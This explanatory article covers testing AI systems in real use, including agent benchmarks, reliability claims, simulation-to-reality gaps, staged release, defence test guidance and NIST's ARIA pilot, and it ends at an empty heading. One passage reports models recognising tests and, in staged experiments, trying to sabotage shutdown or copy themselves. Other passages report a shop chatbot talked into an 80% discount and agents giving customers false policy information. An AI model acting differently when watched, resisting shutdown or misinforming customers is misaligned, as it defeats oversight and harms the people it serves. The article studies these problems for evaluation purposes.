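# Testing AI systems in real environments: functionality, reliability and cybersecurity

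## What is tested and what counts as a failure

Testing an AI system in a real environment means measuring how it behaves where people use it, or in a close reproduction of that setting, with the customers, data, hardware and attackers it will encounter. Most published scores instead come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Developers usually use benchmarks because they are easy to repeat and make two systems easy to compare. In addition to an average score, engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making want to know how often a system fails, under which conditions, and how badly. Field testing of AI borrows much of its method from these industries.

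An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using software tools. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, looks up bookings, cancels flights and pays refunds. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for such work, uses a language model to play the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the booking database is in the state that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent told the customer the required facts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a version with 50 airline cases that keeps essentially the same rule. In that version, a second model also judges whether the agent obeyed the airline's policy, but its judgement does not affect the score.

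An agent can therefore earn full marks while misinforming the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by three models from 2025 and found that 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes contained at least one breach, such as a false statement about policy or an action the rules forbid. In one run, a passenger with a delayed flight falsely claimed Gold membership. The agent retrieved her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". Nothing in the database had changed, so the run scored 1.0. In another run, the agent gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that left at 11 p.m. A language model made the first judgement on each run, and the researchers then read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94% of them. Newer models may well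 break fewer rules, but the benchmark's score would not show whether they do.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, because in many of them the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, compared with up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tend to volunteer every detail at once and stay polite when things go wrong. Of the conversations that passed the benchmark, participants rated 33% as failed or only partly successful. They rated 70.6% of those that failed it as successes. The participants were paid volunteers playing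 customers, with nothing of their own at stake, so results in a live service could differ again.

### Four properties of one agent

*Functionality* is whether the system does its intended job for the people who use it. For the airline's agent, that means passengers with a valid claim get their money and everyone else gets a correct explanation. Customers often judge whether a system works. After complaints about false answers from its chatbot, the payments company Klarna reversed its plan to replace all its human service agents, according to Fortune.

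*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. If an agent handles 99% of requests correctly and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 requests without an error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). In the runs that Cao and colleagues examined, GPT-5 solved 92% of retail tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58% in all four. A sales demonstration is closer to the first number, while a customer who gets one attempt may have a task that the agent solves only some of the time. Conversely, an agent that hands every request to a human will almost never pay a wrong refund, but it does no useful work.

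*Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests it with tool timeouts, altered date formats and reworded requests ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"), and counts it as one part of reliability. Separating robustness from reliability is more useful for the airline, because its agent might work every day on tidy messages in standard English and fail when the customers change. The customers most at risk may also be the hardest to simulate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulations least faithful for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

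*Cybersecurity* is resistance to deliberate attempts to misuse, mislead or disable the system, or to extract data from it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a social media account of a customer who spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot into a discount, then into larger ones, until it issued a coupon for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. A robustness test would probably have missed this, because it covers accidental variation in wording, whereas an attacker keeps trying until something works. An agent that fails on one phrasing in ten thousand is robust by most measures, but a patient attacker can still find that phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues do not cover attacks, so a high score on their measures is not evidence of security.

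### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. A statement such as "Our agent is 95% reliable" cannot be tested on its own.

A *failure* is an event, defined before the test, in which the system does not do what its operator requires or does something forbidden. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable ways of reaching a right answer, such as privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. They also count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. How much hangs on the definition is visible in the retail runs, which Cao and colleagues scored twice:

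| Model | Success by the benchmark's rule | Success with no breach of policy, accuracy or the customer's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Both columns cover the same conversations, but Mistral's model beats Kimi's under one definition and loses to it under the other. A tester who chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. The researchers acknowledge that the stricter rule also has a weakness, because it treats every breach as equally bad. An airline would want breaches graded by severity, since a departure time that is wrong by six hours does more harm than an unanswered question about baggage.

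The *operating envelope* is the set of users, inputs, places, tools and conditions that the claim covers. For the refund agent, it might cover typed English messages from logged-in customers about bookings less than a year old, handled with a particular model, policy document and payment system. A telephone call in Portuguese would be outside this envelope, even if the agent could handle it. Pan and colleagues would also include how far conditions may drift and which attacks the system should withstand.

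*Evidence* comes from tests before release and records of use afterwards, and it has to concern the exact configuration in service. With all three parts in place, the airline could make a claim specific enough to be shown wrong. For example, it could claim that in English text chats with logged-in customers, the agent has at least a 90% chance of completing 1,000 refund requests with no forbidden payment and no false statement of policy.

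### Why a count is not a rate

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which a tester counts failures, measured in miles, hours, tasks or tool calls. Suppose the airline finds twelve wrong refunds in a month. The agent's error rate is 3% if it handled 400 requests but 0.003% if it handled 400,000, and the human staff may well have a higher error rate than 0.003%.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed reports from self-driving car tests on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The event recorded was a disengagement, meaning that the car left autonomous mode. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. These figures imply that Waymo drove roughly 2.7 million miles and Zoox just under 100,000.

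News reports of chatbot failures nearly always give only the number of failures, usually one. CX Foundation (2026), a trade site, describes a Facebook support agent that invented a ticket number for a customer in April 2026. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records a car dealer's chatbot that quoted the wrong trade-in price. These reports show what can go wrong, but readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many conversations each agent handled, so Pan and colleagues use incident stories only to classify causes.

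A percentage can hide the same gap. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) give the example of an "11% hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a confident false output) and ask what it is 11% of, for whom, and under which conditions. If the refund agent hallucinated in 11% of its sentences, it would be a very different product than if it hallucinated in 11% of its conversations.

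### The layers that can fail

Turning a passenger's complaint into a payment involves the chips that do the arithmetic, the model that produces the text, the surrounding software and tools, and the people who supervise or act on the result.

The troublesome fault in chips is silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. A defective processor core could miscalculate a refund total, and every later step would use that total as if it were correct.

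Air Canada's chatbot is the standard example of a failure in the model. It told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such rule. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and held the airline liable, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. It made no difference to the customer or the tribunal which component had produced the error.

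The software around the agent failed in one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues studied. A simulated passenger with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent refused, found her a new flight for $186 and asked her to confirm. The program playing the passenger answered yes but put its end-of-session marker in the same message, so the conversation closed before the agent could make the booking. On a live service, the same fault would leave a passenger without a seat. The benchmark scored the run as a success because the database had not changed.

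Pan and colleagues mention a case relevant to the human layer, a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government. It contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI. They class this mainly as a component failure, but it also seems to be a human one, because nobody at the firm caught the errors before the report reached the client. An airline employee who reads "Gold member" in the agent's summary and pays out without opening the profile also fails to check the AI's output.

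Sometimes a system fails even though no single layer appears to be at fault. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part could pass its tests when tested alone. Pan and colleagues therefore classify failures by how the system went wrong as well as where. Their categories include faults in a component, faults in the agent's working loop (for example, a refund agent retries a slow payment call and pays twice), actions beyond the agent's authority (such as the 80% coupon), and breakdowns among several agents or in how they are overseen. A serious incident can involve all of these at once.

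### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it is fit for its use. US agencies group both under the name TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. To verify the refund agent, a tester checks that no refund exceeds the fare paid and that the agent confirms a customer's identity before opening a booking. To validate it, the tester needs passengers with real problems and has to find out whether they got the right result with reasonable effort.

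τ-bench's comparison of databases is verification, and it can be no better than the answer that the task's author wrote down. The passenger with the unmade booking shows the risk. The author had foreseen only refusals, so if the agent had completed the new booking, which the airline's policy allows, its score would have dropped from one to zero. Some of the conversations that people rated as successes against the benchmark's verdict may have been of this kind. In others the customer may simply have been pleased to get something the policy forbids, so customer satisfaction cannot stand in for verification either.

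Both jobs are harder for AI than for ordinary software. Given the same booking and rules, a conventional refund calculator returns the same sum every time, so it will keep passing a test unless someone changes the code or the data. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request well once and badly the next time. Customers also phrase requests and act on the replies in many different ways. Schwartz and Waters call this "user entropy" and argue that it and the model's randomness compound each other. Testing a single refund rule with 1,000 phrasings, ten times each, takes 10,000 conversations. Schwartz and Waters have an interest in the argument because they are promoting a forum that runs large trials with human participants for sponsors, but the drop in success that Zhou and colleagues measured with real people is consistent with it.

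The system may change after testing, for example when the airline revises its baggage policy, an engineer edits the agent's instructions or the supplier replaces the model. Pan and colleagues hold that the operator should document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. In conventional code, a programmer can often trace which functions an edit affects and retest those. But nobody can tell by reading a new model's parameters which answers about refunds will change, so replacing the model could mean repeating most of the tests.

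## Test environments, from simulation to live use

Any change to an AI system may call for another round of tests, so developers run most tests where they are cheap and a failure hurts nobody, and repeat a smaller number in settings closer to real use. They usually start in simulation, add real hardware and then move to a closed site. In live use, the system at first only records what it would have done, then acts under supervision, and then serves a small share of users. Later tests tend to be more expensive and harder to repeat. Some projects skip steps, and developers often return to simulation after a failure at a late step.

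*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and illustrates them with a one-armed, wheeled robot that carries orders from a restaurant's kitchen to its tables. The robot must not hit people or drive faster than 0.8 metres per second, and it must stop within 0.3 metres of the right table.

### Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop

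To simulate the robot, a tester needs a map of the restaurant, models of the sensors, motors and floor, and virtual guests. The simulator records the robot's path, speed, collisions and delivery times, along with the exact position of every chair. Building the simulation takes skilled work, but running a thousand more deliveries afterwards takes little beyond computing time, and the tester can replay any failure. Of the 59 papers in the review that deal mainly with test environments, 43 are about simulation and 13 are about tests in the real world.

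A simulator cannot reveal failures caused by things it does not include. For example, a robot's laser can miss a glass tabletop, but this failure will never appear in a simulation without glass tabletops. Friction, bending materials and sensor noise are hard to model even when the tester knows they matter.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real hardware receives simulated signals. The robot's own computer gets artificial camera and laser data, and its motor commands go back into the simulation. This lets the tester record response times, memory use and lost messages on the computer that the robot will use in service. At full speed, the robot would travel 40 centimetres during a half-second delay, which is more than the permitted distance from the table. A fast office workstation might never have shown that delay. The tester has to pay for the hardware and its connections, and the simulation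 has to run in real time. Dirty lenses and worn wheels still go unnoticed, because the sensors and wheels exist only in software.

Engineers can include more of the real machine in a simulated test. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives around an empty hall while its software receives simulated images. In mixed-reality testing, the software receives real camera images with virtual obstacles added.

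### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the same run in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap misleads testers. When simulated conditions are easier than real ones, real failures do not appear in the simulation, which gives testers false confidence. Simulation can also raise false alarms, which lead engineers to look for defects that the real machine does not have.

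Both happened in an experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car around indoor tracks and ran the same courses in a digital copy of the rooms. One of their two driving programs was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, which it had learned from 50 laps of real driving. The other was modular: it located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path and followed it. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On an easy course, neither program failed in any environment. On the harder ones, the failures were as follows:

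| Program and course | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular program, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

A tester who used only the simulator would have rejected the neural network on the bend, where the real car never failed, and approved it for the room where the real car left the track every time.

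To find out why the modular program failed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles instead of its sensor readings. It then completed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation, so the failures came from how it perceived obstacles. The simulated sensor readings had been too clean to reveal this. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car's left turns were 45% too tight and its right turns 14% too tight, perhaps because the calibration had relied on right turns.

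Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests on every course, so mixed reality seems the best compromise, but the samples are small. If the modular program were equally likely to fail on the track and in simulation, a split as lopsided as four failures to none would occur about 8% of the time. It is also unclear how far results from a model car indoors apply to full-size vehicles.

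When researchers have several control programs, they can check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Suppose three programs for the restaurant robot complete 80%, 70% and 40% of real deliveries, and 60%, 65% and 30% of simulated ones. Four measures are in use:

- Mean bias error is the average of simulated minus real success, as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, defines it. Here it is (−20 − 5 − 10)/3, or about −12 percentage points, so the simulator is pessimistic.
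- Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. Here r ≈ 0.93.
- Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Here it is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.
- Mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, counts how much a wrong ranking matters. For each program, the tester finds every rival that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success, and averages these over all programs. Here it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.067.

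This simulator ranked the wrong system first, despite a high correlation of 0.93 with real results. The rank violation is low because choosing that system would lower the real success rate by only ten points.

Recent robot-arm studies differ on how closely simulated success rates match real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports that they were close on three tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one comparison, although the simulator mostly ranked the programs correctly. Both papers evaluate simulators that they introduce. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) instead checked an existing simulator, SimplerEnv, against published real-robot results for five versions of robot control software. Kendall's τ was 0.60, which without ties means that the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly, and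 the rank violation was 0.064. Simulation therefore seems good enough to weed out weak programs, but choosing between two good ones still requires tests on the real robot.

A more realistic simulator does not necessarily give more accurate test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Even combining measures does not show which differences between the simulator and the road change a test's result.

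### Closed sites and cyber ranges

On a closed site, the complete machine operates among real floors, light and objects, but with no members of the public present. For the restaurant robot, this could be a mock dining room where employees play guests, chairs block the aisle and a dummy child moves out from behind a table. Cameras can track everything that moves. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a motion-capture system that measured a known distance with an average error of 0.4 millimetres.

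Tests on a closed site are expensive because they need space, staff and set-up time. The same researchers built only one layout for their main track because making several by hand was impractical, and real driving took just over 20 of the experiment's more than 185 hours. Closed-site tests also cover only the situations that someone thought to stage. Employees who know where the robot will turn are unlikely to behave like a family with a pushchair, and a few dozen runs will probably miss a rare fault.

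A cyber range is the equivalent for networks, a replica of an organisation's computers, accounts and data connections that is isolated from the originals. Without this isolation, an AI agent under test could act on other people's systems. The restaurant's range might contain the robot's software, the ordering app, a kitchen tablet and invented customer records. Testers can forge orders, cut the wireless link or take over the tablet. They record every command and message, how far the attacker got, and how long the defenders took to notice.

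Testers can also use ranges to check monitoring systems. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes testing every potential trigger as impossible and proposes that testers set off a simulated backdoor to see whether the monitoring system detects it.

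Much of the cost comes from keeping the replica up to date. If the restaurant has forgotten about an old computer in the cellar, the replica will not include it, and an attacker may find it before the restaurant does. Attacks can also be easier to spot in a replica than on a busy evening, because there may be little ordinary traffic and the defenders expect an attack.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system receives live inputs and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Waiters could steer the restaurant robot by remote control while its software records where it would have gone. Some developers of automated vehicles choose which data to keep in a similar way. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), some vehicles selectively record the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree.

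When the waiter and the software disagree, someone has to review the case to determine who was right. The record is also hard to interpret after the first disagreement. If the waiter goes left where the software would have gone right, every later camera image comes from the waiter's route. Shadow mode therefore cannot reveal mistakes that build up through the software's own actions, or how guests would have reacted to them.

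In medicine, this kind of test is often called a silent trial. Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For six months the program reads the live records of 20,000 admissions and stores its warnings where the treating doctors cannot see them. Researchers then compare the warnings with the diagnoses, which other doctors confirm without seeing the warnings. If 400 patients developed sepsis and the program gave 1,000 warnings, 300 of them for these patients, it detected 75% of the cases. The other 700 warnings were false alarms, about 27 a week.

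The researchers also have to check when each warning came. If 180 of the 300 correct warnings came after doctors had started treatment, the warnings could have helped in only 120 cases, or 30% of all cases. A test on archived records can hide this problem because a laboratory result may appear to have been available at noon when it reached the system at four. In a live test, the system can use only the results that have arrived.

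The hospital needs a live data connection, permission to use the records and experts' time for the diagnoses, but doctors do not see the warnings and so cannot be misled by them. However, if a doctor treats a patient early and the sepsis never develops, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The hospital also cannot learn from this design whether doctors would heed the warnings or grow tired of them. To find out whether patients benefit, it needs a trial in which doctors act on the warnings.

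### Supervised pilots and staged release

In a supervised pilot, the system acts while a person stands ready to intervene. The restaurant robot now delivers meals to paying guests, and an employee walks behind it with a stop button. The restaurant records deliveries, complaints, near misses and every use of the button. It pays for both the robot and the employee, so the pilot is likely to cost more than ordinary service. When the employee presses the button, nobody knows whether the robot would have stopped by itself. The restaurant also cannot observe how the robot copes alone, or what guests do when no employee is nearby.

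Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has gone through these steps in Denver. It spent several months preparing with people in the driver's seat. In July 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that cars in Denver and three other cities would soon drive with no one behind the wheel, at first for employees only. In late August, after more than a month of such rides in dozens of new vehicles, the company told The Colorado Sun (2026) that it would open the service to the public "very soon", but gave no date.

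Employees are convenient first passengers because they can report faults in detail, but they know the technology better than most customers and may be more forgiving. Rides in July and August also do not test how the cars handle snow, although Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather. The company made training runs for winter conditions in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York regions, according to Quartz (2026).

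In a staged release, the system is no longer under constant supervision, but it serves a limited number of users. A chain with 100 restaurants might put the robot in one of them, and an airline might send 1% of its chats to a new version of its refund agent. The operator decides beforehand what result would stop the release, then compares failures, complaints and completed tasks with those of the old system. If the operator assigns customers to the two versions at random, the release can also test whether the new one serves them better.

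The operator can test with real users at a moderate cost, but failures now affect some of those users. Small stages also miss rare faults. If the robot spills hot soup once in 10,000 deliveries, there is only about an 18% chance of seeing a spill in a first stage of 2,000 deliveries. Problems that depend on scale, such as 100 robots overloading the same ordering server, won't appear in a single restaurant. The operator also can't predict from a short stage how performance will drift after release.

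There is no standard rule for when a system should move from one test stage to the next. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to approve a release because it holds that no single metric or method can evaluate a vehicle's safety. This seems sensible, but the decision still depends partly on the judgement of a company that wants to launch.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have traditionally split this sequence in two. *Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and helps engineers improve it. *Operational testing* checks whether representative personnel can carry out a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. Measuring the restaurant robot's stopping distance would be developmental, while letting ordinary waiters use it on a crowded Saturday night would be operational. According to the National Academies, a US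 Air Force aircraft has to pass developmental testing before operational testing starts, and returns to developmental testing if it fails the operational stage.

In 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and relied mostly on improvised methods, according to a National Academies committee's report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The committee also found that AI does not fit neatly into a two-phase testing process. An aircraft's design stays fairly stable between tests, but developers may retrain a model on data from the field, and each new version is partly untested. The committee therefore wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life.

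US defence guidance has since filled some of the gaps. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets out how to test AI operationally. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This data must include unfamiliar conditions and may include faulty inputs. Testers must also evaluate the model within the complete system, including its human operators, and check whether the operators recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual also calls for monitoring in the field and the ability to return to an earlier version.

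However, until test procedures for them mature, the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Pistillo and Stix (2025) point out in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that in June and July 2025, before those procedures were ready, the department contracted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes.

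Guidance on developmental testing is newer. The department published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in 2025. In March 2026, it issued a manual on developmental cybersecurity tests for all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

Enforcing the rules also requires staff. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, and remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover programmes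 outside their expertise.

### Language models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes infer from its input that it is being tested. For example, the customer may be called John Doe, the company may have no history, or a password may be left somewhere too obvious. Simulated customers like those that Zhou and colleagues studied could also reveal the test, because they are more forthcoming and patient than real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises these signs, its test results will overstate how safe it is in live use. The results could also understate its safety if the model treats an artificial scene as fiction and does something it would not do to a real customer.

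Pistillo and Stix link this problem to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In controlled simulations, some models have tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanism or copy themselves to other servers. In many of these experiments, researchers had given the model a conflicting goal, and in 2025 the evidence of scheming without such a goal was still preliminary. Pistillo and Stix consider it plausible that future models will be able to recognise an evaluation. Their memorandum draws on the work of Apollo Research, which runs such evaluations and so has an interest in recommending more of them. Much of the evidence on scheming also comes from staged scenarios, which are harder to trust if models can recognise tests.

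Testers need to measure separately whether a model recognizes tests and whether that changes its behavior. To measure recognition, they can mix transcripts from tests and real use and ask the model how likely each is to be a test. The score is the share of test–real pairs in which the model gives the test transcript the higher probability, so guessing gives a score of 50%. A model with a high score may still behave identically in both settings. To measure the effect on behavior, testers run the same tasks with and without the signs that reveal a test. If the airline's agent paid forbidden refunds in 1% of obvious tests and 4% of disguised ones, the obvious tests would understate the problem by a factor of four. The comparison is limited because the disguise may be imperfect and a model can react to a sign without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

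Using real traffic removes much of the need to disguise a test. The airline could take past conversations, remove the names and booking numbers, cut each one off just before the agent's reply, and let the new model write that reply. Shadow mode does the same with live requests. Both methods work best for testing a single reply, because the recorded customer cannot answer the new model's questions and repeating a tool call could pay a refund twice. Testers therefore have to imitate the tools, so the model may notice that it is being tested. Ordinary traffic also contains few of the situations in which a model could do serious damage.

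Privacy also limits the method. Passengers wrote to the airline for refunds and may not expect their messages to become test material. A message about a grandmother's funeral and a missed flight could identify the sender even without a name. The airline can delete or replace such details, but every replacement makes the conversation look more artificial. If it uses only messages from passengers who agree, those passengers may not be typical of its customers. Keeping the messages inside the company protects them better but prevents outside testers from checking the result.

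Pistillo and Stix recommend starting operational tests with real but low-stakes work, unclassified information and few permissions, then expanding gradually. Any worrying behaviour would send the model back to developmental testing. Real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a model that handles routine paperwork honestly could behave differently once it has more power, so each new permission would need its own test.

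## Testing whether a system does its job in real use

A model can behave naturally throughout a test and still be of little use to the people who rely on it. To find out whether a model is useful, testers have to let people use it and decide what to measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, has combined experts' judgements of an application's answers with the opinions of people who used it. Researchers in medicine and software have run randomised trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a system.

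### NIST's ARIA pilot

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of NIST's programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), according to a 2025 paper of the same name by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. All seven were text chatbots, and each covered at least one of three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything that happens after a certain episode. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it plans trips.

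These harmless tasks stand in for more serious ones. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that keeping a plot twist secret represents withholding information about, say, dangerous biological materials. An unsuitable meal represents poor service to some groups of users, and an invented landmark represents confident false statements. It is unclear how well the substitution works, because developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot that leaks plot twists could still guard dangerous information well.

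Every application went through three levels of testing. In *model testing*, an engineer sends the chatbot a fixed script. The Meal Planner script has eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people try to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by recommending something the user is allergic to or withholding information it should share. In *field testing*, people use the chatbot for their own purposes, such as planning a meal that fits their diet, and stop when they feel they have what they need. They then rate how helpful, accurate and satisfying it was, and say whether they would cook the meal.

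Seven annotators then made 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 of these dialogues, as NIST (2025) reports.

### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST converts the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combines these scores in the Contextual Robustness Index. The index is a tree in which each leaf is one answer about one conversation. NIST averages the answers to each question, then averages the question scores into one score for annotators and one for testers. It averages these two to get the score for that level of testing. For the field testers' answers, NIST uses the median, or middle value, instead of the mean. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

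NIST published the scores of three applications as examples:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (scripted prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In the scripted Meal Planner test, the annotators' answers to five questions gave scores of 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for broken rules, and 4.24 and 5.95 for two aspects of usefulness, for a mean of 6.30. In the field test, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the testers' was 2.03, for a mean of 2.80. The index uses the highest of the three levels' scores, so the overall score is 6.30. Averaging the three would have given 4.16.

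Using the score from the highest-scoring level prevents good results in one kind of test from hiding bad results in another. It also makes the result depend heavily on chance, because the level with the fewest conversations is the most likely to produce an extreme score. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high Meal Planner scores come from small samples. The three trees together are based on 196 sessions, 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers.

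The TV Spoilers score depends heavily on the use of the median rather than the mean. Field testers rated the chatbot 5.00, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They gave it 1.67 for accuracy and 0.0, the best possible score, for avoiding spoilers. The median of these five numbers is 5.00, so the good result on spoilers has no effect. Using the mean, 3.33, would have changed the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming would have determined the overall score.

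NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. The Meal Planner chatbot may have scored worse than the TV chatbot because it does its job less well, because its prompts were harder, or because annotators judge recipes more strictly than plot summaries. Even if all the applications did the same task, NIST could not yet rank them, because the index has no measure of uncertainty.

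Comparisons down a column also need care, because the scripted tests had no user ratings and annotators answered fewer questions about them. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, the Meal Planner scores average 6.30 for scripted prompts, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for field testing, so the gap remains. For TV Spoilers, the averages are 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88. Its field test therefore scored worst overall only because users gave it lukewarm ratings.

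Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the Meal Planner gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the model may handle isolated scripted messages badly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning. The last seems plausible. One prompt is a complaint that the ingredients include no cheese, which makes little sense if the chatbot's recipe contained cheese or if the chatbot never saw the earlier messages. NIST could test this explanation by sending the chatbot the field testers' messages as a script.

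The annotators' judgements were also unstable. When asked before calibration whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not decide in another 111 cases. The violation rate among the definite answers was 29%. In calibration, annotators normally agree on a common reading of the rules, and in the calibrated set the rate was 18% (49 of 267). The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole drop, but an operator could hardly base a decision on either figure.

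Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the problems that recurred across applications. However, the three applications' scores for it were nearly identical in field testing (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42) and identical in red teaming (4.69). Three different chatbots are unlikely to be this similar in verbosity. Only two people annotated this category, so the scores may reflect their habits or the wording of the question.

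A pilot of this size can reveal a weakness worth examining, such as the scripted Meal Planner answers, but it cannot establish how often users will encounter it. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Medical advice for the public

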